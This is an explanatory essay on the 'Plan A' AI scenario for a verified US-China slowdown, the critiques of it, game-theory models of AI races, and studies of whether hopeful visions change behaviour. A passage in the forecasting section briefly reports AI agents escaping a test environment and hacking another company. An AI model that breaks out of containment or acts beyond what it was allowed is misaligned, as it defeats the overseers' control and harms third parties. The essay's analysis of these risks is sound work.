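The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, is the most thorough attempt to apply this test to a hopeful future. Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and their four co-authors describe "Plan A", which they call their positive vision. They recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it, and they try to predict what would follow if governments did.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped write Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices. Everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that serves their interests.

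In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027 and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop racing. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can start by directing all new ones to licensed data centres. They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that large data centres use. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of those chips. Each side then sends inspectors to the other's sites.

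The companies must also publish their research. Everything that happens in the data centres where they train new models becomes public, except the finished models. Customers' conversations take place in separate centres and stay private. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this openness would let outside scientists spot dangerous training methods and let the public see what values a company was giving its AI. He said it would also let firms in other countries catch up, so that no company or government would control all the most capable systems.

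As the deal's final safeguard, each government can threaten to destroy the other's new data centres, using switches built into them. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Kokotajlo reasons that if the deal collapsed, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and a switch is less likely to start a world war. The arrangement resembles nuclear deterrence, but mistaken or opportunistic use is more likely because experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

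The authors don't want the delay to last indefinitely, and Alexander gives three main reasons. First, arms treaties tend not to last. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Second, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might produce something dangerous after a decade or so. Third, as chips and algorithms improve, more people will be able to train a dangerous model on modest equipment. So in the early 2030s the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability as fast as they think safe. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use vast numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment and much else.

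By then AI and robots do most of the work. Americans receive a citizens' dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The second figure is hard to interpret. Paid to some 340 million Americans, it would come to more than $500 trillion a year, many times what the country produces today. It is also 64 times the 2033 figure, although the scenario has governments limiting economic growth to one doubling a year. The scenario ties the dividend to the supply of computing power and adjusts it for steeply falling prices, so the figure depends almost entirely on those two choices. Still, unlike OpenAI's proposed wealth fund, the dividend comes with a number that readers can dispute.

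Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AI systems are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Many people would oppose this handover. Human leaders still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows the same year, although Alexander writes that this timing suits the story and that waiting until 2100 would be acceptable if safety required it.

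Plan A thus supplies the transition that most visions lack. It also fits awkwardly with the argument that cooperation needs a shared vision. Plan A offers its readers an inspiring vision, but the two governments in the story cooperate for reasons other than a shared vision. Both fear losing control, China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, and each can inspect and punish the other.

### The alternatives, and a floor for rivals

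The scenario compares Plan A with four other courses the United States could take, listed here from the fastest to the slowest.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed |
| C | Slows by a few months for safety, using up some of its lead over China |
| B | Slows down itself and holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
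| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and scales up gradually |
| S | Joins an international agreement to shut down frontier development |

Critics in the AI Futures Project expect Plan D, the default, to end in a loss of control or, if the AI stays obedient, in a tiny group holding enormous power. Plan C gives only as much time as the lead allows, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months. The critics have more sympathy for Plan S, a complete halt, but doubt governments would agree to it or keep to it for long. Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce the evidence needed to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

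The authors recommend Plan A but put the chance that something like it happens at only 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Lawfare reported that by August 2026, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He made the change after a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Kokotajlo also sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments do adopt Plan A. Together, his estimates imply about a 15% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

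Plan A will probably not happen, but Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right course to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander gives a more practical reason, which he attributes to Kokotajlo: voters can use Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres, retraining workers or loosening safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A. If it isn't, Alexander says, they should demand something better. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

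A vision is useful as a floor because it lets people compare policies without first agreeing on an ideal society. But Plan A benefits from the assumption that the American government acts wisely for more than a decade. Many policies would look good on that assumption, so it is unfair to compare Plan A's imagined results with the likely results of a rival policy.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, acknowledges that no one has written out the competing proposals in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and invites people to try. These proposals include an indefinite halt, treaties that limit each country's stock of AI chips, a single international project modelled on CERN, and a version of Plan A that starts with regulation at home. Until someone writes out those scenarios, Plan A may be ahead of them partly because more work has gone into it.

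### Too many unlikely steps

Many readers thought too much had to go right for Plan A to work. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and replied that every real future contains unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less believable. That defends a forecast but not a plan, because a plan needs particular unlikely events to happen, not just any. If a plan has five necessary steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, all five will succeed about 17% of the time.

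Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, gives a better answer. He says Plan A would still do some good if governments carried out only part of it, or carried it out badly. Inspections and open research would be useful even without a dividend or a data centre in Mongolia. If that is right, readers should judge the plan mainly by its first few steps, because the later ones matter less to anyone deciding what to do now.

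The first few steps also face the most political obstacles. Mowshowitz quotes some critics who think the United States would only sign a deal that left China permanently behind, which China would never sign. Mowshowitz grants that there may be no terms both would accept, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until the parties signed them. A reader commenting on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* found the American side just as doubtful, arguing that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and that a government alarmed by AI might simply take over the companies.

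Kokotajlo has changed his mind on one of these points. He told Lawfare he now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, because domestic regulation is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He also thinks Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, may be right that talking so much about a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. These admissions are good evidence for the value of scenario scrutiny, since critics could find the weak point only because the scenario set out a specific order of events. They are also a reason to be cautious about using the published version as a guide.

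In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson raises a problem with the pause itself. Computing power would keep accumulating during the pause, so if the deal failed, the race would restart much faster. He compares the new data centres to flammable structures that a city builds while holding off a fire. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI progress ten times as fast, and his colleague Larsen's estimate implies a considerably stronger effect. Their answer is the switches that would destroy the new data centres, so the plan can't easily do without its most alarming feature. Larsen suggests a variant that would avoid some of the danger by limiting the amount of computing power in the first place.

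### Ships, chips and superintelligence

George Hotz, who founded a company that makes driver-assistance devices, thinks *AI 2040* overrates intelligence. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, Hotz (2026) points out that suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes, and a cargo ship from China takes three weeks however intelligent the customer is. Making a chip takes three months and hardly involves people, so replacing them with AI would save little time.

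Kokotajlo argues that AI systems and robots would bring rapid growth by acting as a new workforce. Human populations grow slowly, but factories can make robots quickly, and the robots can then build more factories. Some of Hotz's examples don't refute this argument. A three-month production time, for instance, delays each chip but doesn't limit how many a factory can make at once. The time needed to build a new chip factory is a more serious constraint, and no one has yet shown how much AI could shorten it.

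Mowshowitz thinks the growth forecasts are too optimistic but that the recommendations still make sense without them. That is true of inspections and open research, but slower growth would weaken the plan's appeal. Alexander tells people who want faster progress that Plan A offers them even more than they are asking for, including a cure for cancer by 2035. If growth were modest, there would be less to share, and people who lose from a slowdown would be harder to win over.

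Much of this stems from a disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming soon. To someone who thinks it isn't, Plan A imposes heavy burdens to deal with an imaginary danger. Hotz calls it a plan for "autocracy" and expects it to produce a government that confiscates people's computer hardware. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure who is right and proposes a way for the two camps to cooperate. They could agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and agree to take a slowdown more seriously if enough of them appeared. Both camps could accept this, since sceptics expect the signs never to appear and worried people expect them soon. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many earlier red lines.

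### Life after work

By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, compared with roughly 60% of adults today. When 80,000 Hours asked what that would feel like, Kokotajlo said people would have new homes and feel incredibly wealthy, but he also expected massive social disruption, some good and some bad. He thought political factions would collapse and re-form around different questions, and new ideologies, many discovered by AI, would replace old ones. People would still think at human speed, which would slow the changes somewhat, but they would live among a larger population of machines thinking a hundred times faster.

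Many readers will find this bleak even with the money. Kokotajlo himself lists mass unemployment among the five great dangers of superintelligence because governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Plan A eventually puts nearly everyone in that position, living on a payment that a future government could cut.

He answers that power would be more widely spread than after a race. Many companies in many countries would offer similar AI systems, and the public could inspect how each one was trained. That might well stop a company from secretly manipulating an election. But workers have also held power because they could strike, and people without jobs can't. In the scenario, AI advisers are meant to help voters see which policies serve them and to make governments more responsive. Once voters could no longer strike, they would need both the advisers and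 the dividend to keep working in their favour.

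## How could a shared picture of the future help rivals cooperate?

The two governments in Plan A stop racing because they fear losing control and can inspect each other's data centres. Advocates of positive visions hope that a shared picture of the future could also bring rivals together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a good way to examine this hope because using it means specifying which belief or incentive the vision is supposed to change.

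Suppose two AI developers must each choose between racing and being careful, which means testing thoroughly and accepting delays. The numbers below are invented. A higher number means an outcome the developer likes better.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

This is an assurance game. Both developers do best when both are careful, but a developer that expects its rival to race should race too, since it would then get 4 instead of 0. A's decision therefore depends on the probability, p, that it thinks B will be careful. A's expected payoff is 10p if it is careful and 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p, if it races. Being careful is better only when p is greater than 4/7, so each developer needs to be more than about 57% confident that the other will be careful.

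A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or be careful will race, because it expects a payoff of 5.5 from racing and 5 from being careful. Two developers can therefore end up in a race because they doubt each other, even though both would prefer that they both be careful.

A vision might prevent this by making each developer more confident that the other will be careful. It might also make the future they would reach together look better. If being careful together were worth 14 instead of 10, A would compare 14p with 4 + 3p, and would need to be only about 36% (4/11) confident that the other developer would be careful. A developer that put the chance at 50% would now be careful.

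### Common knowledge and focal points

Suppose developers A and B both privately come to want the same future, and each decides to be careful if the other will. If A doesn't know that B has changed its mind, A will still race. Even if A finds out, it has to consider whether B knows that A has changed its mind too, because B will race if it still expects A to. To remove all such doubts, the developers need common knowledge of each other's intentions, meaning that each knows the other's intentions, knows that the other knows its own, and so on.

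The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used common knowledge to explain why societies hold public ceremonies and why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl. Viewers learn about the product and that millions of others have just seen the same advertisement, which matters for products that people want only if others have them. By the same reasoning, rivals could achieve more by endorsing a vision together in public than by each admiring it in private. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that experts from many institutions work out attractive policies and draft agreements in advance. When AI began to transform the world too visibly to ignore, they would have a plan ready, "with everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that it was a good one.

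Public endorsements can be insincere, however. In the example, a developer that plans to race gets 7 if its rival is careful and only 4 if its rival races too, so it will gladly sign a statement that reassures the rival. If honest and dishonest developers would both sign, A learns very little about B from B's signature.

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable as recently as January, so each company now has more reason to think that its rivals would welcome restraint. But such statements are easy to make, and a company would give its rivals stronger evidence by delaying a profitable model or letting in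 inspectors. The executives also didn't need a shared picture of the future to agree that safety research needed more time.

The example leaves out another difficulty, which is that developers can be careful in many ways. They could test for longer, limit their computing power or stop altogether. Two developers that both mean to be careful may choose different measures, and each may then accuse the other of cheating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can often settle on the same option without discussing it because it stands out to all of them. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

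Schelling called such an option a focal point. A vision has to be specific to provide one. A developer can't work out when to stop from the phrase "AI that benefits all of humanity". Plan A includes a stopping point, a pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, although people would still argue about whether a particular system had reached that level.

### When a better future makes racing more tempting

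In the example so far, a developer that races alone does worse than one that is careful alongside a careful rival. Many people believe the opposite is true of advanced AI, because whoever builds it first might dominate everyone else. Suppose racing alone is worth 12, while being careful together is still worth 10. If the rival is careful with probability p, racing is now worth 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p, and being careful is worth 10p. Being careful would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability.

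The developers are now in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will be careful, so no public ceremony or focal point will help. A more attractive shared future could still help by making it worth more to be careful together. Suppose that outcome is worth 14 and A thinks B will be careful with probability p. A then expects 14p from being careful and 4 + 8p from racing, so it should be careful when p is above 2/3.

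However, a developer that won alone would also enjoy many of the future's benefits, including the cures, the wealth and the power. If the vision also raises the lone winner's prize from 12 to 16, racing is worth 4 + 12p. Being careful is worth 14p, which would again be better only if p were greater than 2, so cooperation fails. A brighter future can make winning alone more attractive by as much as it does cooperation. An essay about how much good powerful AI could do is likely to have both effects. To help, a vision has to improve the shared outcome more than the solitary one, perhaps by describing a peace or a public trust that no lone winner could have.

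Visions can change the other payoffs too. In the original table, each developer needs to be 57% confident that the other will be careful before choosing to be careful itself. If everyone believes a promise that the winner of a race will share its gains, so that a careful loser gets 3 instead of 0, this threshold falls to 25%. But if the vision only persuades people that everything will turn out well even after a race, so that racing together is worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold rises from 57% to 67%. A warning has the opposite effect, lowering the threshold to 25% if it convinces both developers that racing together is worth only 1.

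In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that placing a high value on the shared benefits is only one of five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The others are trusting one another, believing that a race would harm everyone, having little to lose if a rival doesn't cooperate, and having little to gain by not cooperating themselves.

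### Drexler's thousandfold pie

Drexler argues that abundance would favour sharing over winning alone. His 2018 talk and a 2024 article with the same title start from competition for resources. When the total is fixed, one side can gain only if the other loses. Advanced AI might increase the total a thousandfold, so nearly everyone could become far better off. Drexler calls such futures "Paretotopian", after the economists' term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that benefits someone and harms no one.

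The argument depends on how much people value additional wealth. Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose that two rivals have 1 unit each today and that AI will expand the total to 1,000. They can agree to take 500 each, or one can try to seize everything, with a 60% chance of getting all 1,000 and a 40% chance of being left with 1. With logarithmic utility, 500 units are worth 6.2, 1,000 are worth 6.9, and 1 is worth zero. The gamble is therefore worth 60% of 6.9, or 4.1, much less than the 6.2 from sharing. A rival with linear utility, who values every extra unit as much as the last, would fight instead, because the gamble yields 600.4 units on average and sharing yields only 500.

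The next table shows the chance of winning above which trying to take everything is better than sharing equally, if the loser always keeps 1 unit.

| Size of the pie | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 44% |
| 100 | 85% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% |

With logarithmic utility, a larger pie makes fighting harder to justify, but only if trying to grab everything carries some risk. A rival that was certain to win would still take all 1,000 units rather than settle for 500. Drexler accepts this and argues that greed provokes opposition and that a war could destroy much more than the winner stood to gain. Abundance lowers the risk needed to deter a grab from 30% with a pie of 10 units to 10% with a pie of 1,000. Some risk is still needed, so Drexler's rivals share partly out of fear.

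Drexler also admits that the logarithmic scale doesn't quite match how people feel. On that scale, moving from half the pie to nine-tenths is worth the same whether the pie is small or enormous. But he argues that someone who lives on $100,000 a year would be far more excited by a chance to double it than by the difference between $100 million and $200 million. He adds that the argument works only if people in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion. If the wealth arrives a little each year, rivals may fight over each year's growth much as they do now.

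The argument is weaker for some of the people with the most influence over AI development. As William MacAskill summarises it in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, "most people" should care much more about whether abundance arrives than about the size of their share. But most people don't decide how fast a company builds AI. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little if one of them fails, and so may want each to pursue the highest average profit. This preference is close to linear utility, which favours the 60% gamble. The same is true of anyone with unbounded aims, such as filling as much of the universe as possible with a favoured kind of life.

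Status causes a different problem. If each rival mainly wants more than the other, an equal split gives neither an advantage, whether they have 1 unit each or 500. Drexler thinks abundance would help a little, because the rich could stay far ahead while everyone else lived well. But he concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". Rulers and company heads presumably want such power more than most people do.

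The rivals also have to believe that they will receive their shares. Suppose a rival that agrees to split the 1,000 units will be left with 1 if the other breaks the agreement. On the logarithmic scale, sharing is then better than the 60% gamble only if the other is more than 67% likely to honour the deal. Drexler thinks defensive technology could protect the weaker side, so that one party's wealth need not threaten another's security, but he leaves the full argument for elsewhere. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that rivals must find the coming abundance credible enough to affect what they do now. A government that regards a thousandfold expansion as science fiction will keep competing for today's resources.

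### What models of AI races find

Researchers have built more detailed models of competition in AI. One of the earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

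The model also includes "enmity", or how much each team minds if another succeeds. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable anyone is, and capability varies over the same range as safety. Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives a 50% chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and no chance when it is 0.5. Halving enmity helps less when more teams compete. With five teams, it reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

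They suggest that teams could reduce enmity by "agreeing to common aims", sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Of these models' results, this one best supports the idea of a shared vision. But the vision would have to make each team less worried about who wins, which is much harder than getting them all to look forward to a cure for cancer. Amodei's coalition of democracies might reduce that worry only among its own members.

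More recent models give a larger role to danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the decisive military advantage expected from superintelligence, the usual reason for racing to build it, also makes the race extremely dangerous. The race raises the risk of war between great powers, and the winner might lose control of the system it built. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes a similar case. If racing is dangerous even for the winner, each country most prefers that nobody race, then that it race alone, then that both race, and last that only its rival race. The first example had the same order of preferences, and there confidence in the other side was enough for cooperation.

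*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for how dangerous racing must be before it stops being worthwhile against a rival that has paused. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. By the same formula, a vision that convinced leaders that winning was twice as good would raise the 10% threshold to about 18%, so they would race at higher levels of risk. A commenter noted that the prize may look especially large to a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing in time to save their own life. The medical promises in the company visions could therefore make some executives less willing to wait.

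*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. In one case, the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure superintelligence can be built. According to the paper's formulas, they can then sustain a pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. But until it is about 8.9 times as bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. If the loser can instead expect 30% of what the winner gets, the two figures fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share the benefits would therefore let states cooperate even if they feared catastrophe less. Much of what the company visions describe, such as cheap medicine for poor countries, could be part of such a promise, but a rival state would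 need a reason to believe it.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is the most realistic in letting its two companies change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the further the leading company gets ahead of it, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. When this risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, pacing, which means staying level with safety research, is stable, but racing regardless of what the other company does no longer is. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, but the two companies would be better off pacing.

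In one of their examples, a company's progress raises its own profits twice as fast as it lowers its rival's, and safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. The companies can sustain pacing once the risk of disaster reaches 0.5 in the model's units, and racing remains stable up to a risk of 1. At 0.9, the leader should pace if its rival will too. If the rival will race throughout, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races immediately. Between 0.5 and 1, a shared vision might help because the companies need only settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

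In the same model, a brighter vision can be harmful. Suppose each company believed that its own progress would raise its profits three times as fast as the rival's progress lowered them, instead of twice as fast. The companies could then sustain pacing only above a risk of 1, so at a constant risk of 0.9 they would race. Faster safety research would have the opposite effect. If safety research advanced at 90% of top speed in the original example, pacing would be possible at a risk of 0.1. Money spent on safety research might therefore do more for cooperation than the same money spent on describing the future.

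The models appear to give conflicting results on openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling two bitterly hostile teams how capable they both are raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond when a rival speeds up. Real companies can respond too, so openness is more likely to help them. When the risk of disaster is moderate, Fudenberg and Koh's companies can sustain pacing only if each can see the other's new AI models soon enough, no matter how much both want to.

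Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, also emphasise danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) concludes that countries will have reason to accelerate until they build ways to coordinate based on "a common knowledge of the global risks". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

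All these results depend on payoffs that the researchers chose, but in reality the payoffs depend on what leaders believe. Leaders who think the danger is negligible are in a prisoner's dilemma, or may even prefer a race, whatever the true risk. Real people also don't always choose the mathematically optimal strategy, so laboratory experiments on avoiding a shared disaster are useful.

### How talk of a race can start one

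If public statements can raise rivals' confidence in each other, they can also lower it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the growing habit of describing AI development as a race, and the risk that either this talk or an actual race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

In the original example, suppose that each developer is 65% confident that the other will be careful. This is above the 57% they need, so both are careful. Someone then persuades A that B is secretly racing, and A's confidence falls to 50%. A starts to race. B sees this and races too, which seems to prove that the warning was right. Because both developers will be careful only if both are confident, people who spread distrust have an easier task than people who try to build trust. Rivals can also share a story about an unavoidable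 race, and it can become a focal point just as a hopeful one can.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how American companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China. In 2017, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Yet China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

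The article also gives an example of how the story affects the other side. In 2025, the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One person's remark is thin evidence, but it describes how one side's talk of a race can weaken the case for caution on the other.

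Still, the race is partly real. According to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though Chinese companies spend far less on it than American ones. Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that the language of a race partly reflected real changes in strategy. Talk of cooperation would not remove this rivalry, but less talk of a race might keep companies and governments from exaggerating it.

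An article in Lawfare criticises the comparison of AI competition to a race, because AI competition has no finish line. AI knowledge also spreads quickly, as competitors copy one another's methods. If a lead lasts only a few months, racing alone is worth less than the 12 or 16 in the example, and cooperation becomes easier. But uncertainty about where the finish line is can also keep competitors racing. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes a warning that, since no one knows where it is, the only rule becomes "don’t slow down, and don’t help anyone else speed up".

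### Fighting over which good future

Rivals may all want a good future and still disagree about which one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who would rather have coffee together than apart but have different favourite cafés. Wanting to be together isn't enough to settle where they go, because either café would be a stable choice. Once they were both at one, neither friend would leave to sit alone at the other.

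The same problem can prevent an agreement on AI. Suppose two governments could stop racing on terms worth 12 to the first and 8 to the second, or on terms worth 8 to the first and 12 to the second. If both give way, they compromise and get 10 each. If both insist on their own terms, the talks fail and they race, for 4 each. A government should insist if it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that the other will give way. If both think so, they will race, although either agreement would have been better for both.

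A shared vision could make it harder for rival governments to agree on terms. Once each knows how much the other wants the good future, it may conclude that the other will accept almost any terms to reach it. Each then has more reason to hold out for the terms it prefers.

Permanent terms would make compromise harder still. Suppose that AI might fix the terms of an agreement for centuries, so that a government's preferred terms are worth 15 to it and the other's are worth only 5. A compromise still gives each 10, but a government should now insist if there is more than a 1/6 chance that the other will give way. In 1998, the political scientist James Fearon argued more generally that rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for a better one before they sign. Visions in which humanity's future is settled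 for good therefore give rivals the most to fight over.

Rivals can sometimes reach a bargain more easily because they want different things. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes one proposal based on this idea, called Stratified Utopia. Some people care mostly about family, familiar places and the near future, while others want to create as much value as possible across distant galaxies. If the first group kept the Earth and the solar system and the second took the rest, each might get about 99% of what it wanted.

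Two groups can't make such a division when both want something that can't be split, such as a holy site. The usual suggestion is a lottery, but according to the survey, nobody has worked out how to organise or enforce one in a world with advanced AI. The company heads' main disagreement is over who should control the most capable systems, and that control may also be impossible to split. A lottery for it would be especially hard to enforce, because the winner would gain the power to ignore any conditions.

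## Do hopeful stories change behaviour?

The game-theory models treat a company or a government as a single player with settled goals. Real companies and governments also respond to engineers, voters and campaigners, who each decide whether to give time, money or a career to AI safety. Advocates of positive visions believe that a picture of a good future moves these people to act, while fear mostly numbs them. Psychologists have tested both claims, usually on health, personal goals or climate change, and more recently on AI.

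### Imagining a better society

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test. It draws on the sociologist Ruth Levitas's idea that a utopia can spur people to change their society, give them a standard for criticising it, or offer them an escape from it. In one experiment, 201 American adults completed a questionnaire, some of them after writing about their own ideal society. Those who wrote were more willing to take part in public life, for example by volunteering or giving money to an organisation that works for change. They averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, against 4.34 for the others. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, so a typical writer scored higher than about 63% of the people who had written nothing. The writers were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to think it fair, by 0.45 and 0.50 standard deviations,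 but they were no keener on daydreaming.

In another experiment, with 197 Americans, describing an ideal society also made people more willing to act, but only if they did so before describing their own society.

These are modest effects on what people said, minutes after a writing exercise, that they would do. Fernando and colleagues didn't check whether anyone later volunteered or gave money. The participants also invented their own utopias, which is closer to a worldbuilding workshop than to reading an essay by the head of an AI company.

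The content of the utopia seems to matter too. Fernando's group later compared two common kinds, a green utopia where people live in harmony with nature and a science-fiction utopia full of advanced technology. The green one did more to motivate social change, but most visions of an AI future look more like the science-fiction one.

In *Collective Futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) studied which features of an imagined society go with support for policies today. Across eight studies, they asked 595 people to picture 2050 after some change, such as success in limiting climate change, the legalisation of marijuana or a rise in the power of a religious group. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in matters such as crime, inequality and technology, and in its people's character and values. Only the belief that the change would make people warmer and more moral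 consistently predicted support for it now.

Company leaders write mostly about cures, growth and cheap energy, and much less about how people will treat one another. If Bain and colleagues are right, this is a missed opportunity. But they found a correlation, and people who already favour a policy may imagine nicer consequences. A later survey by Bain's group, of 6,196 people in 24 countries, also gave more support to the leaders' focus on progress. People were more willing to act on climate change if they expected action to bring economic and scientific progress, and also if they expected a more caring community.

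### Enjoying the future too early

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has long studied why people with rosy thoughts about the future sometimes achieve less. She distinguishes expectations, which are judgements that something is likely to happen, from fantasies, which are pleasant daydreams about it, however likely it is. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (2002), Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed 83 German graduates who were looking for work. Two years later, those who had expected to succeed had received more job offers and earned more. Those who had often daydreamed about success had sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less.

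Oettingen's explanation is that a fantasy lets people enjoy success before they have worked for it, so they relax. Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013) found a similar effect on generosity. People who had imagined the happy resolution of a crisis were less willing to help when helping took a lot of money, time or effort, though not when it took only a little. AI safety often requires large sacrifices, so someone who has just read about the end of cancer might sign a petition for safer AI but refuse to wait an extra year for the cure.

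Oettingen's remedy is called mental contrasting, and it goes like this:

1. A person names a wish that matters to them and that they could realistically fulfil.
2. They imagine the best result of fulfilling it, in detail.
3. They ask what stands in the way at present, and imagine that obstacle just as vividly.
4. In a later version of the exercise, they also make a plan of the form "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that".

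Suppose a voter wants a law requiring outside testing of powerful AI. They imagine hospitals using systems that independent experts have checked. Then they realise they have never contacted their representative, because they assume nobody would listen, and they plan to phone the office on the day the bill reaches a committee.

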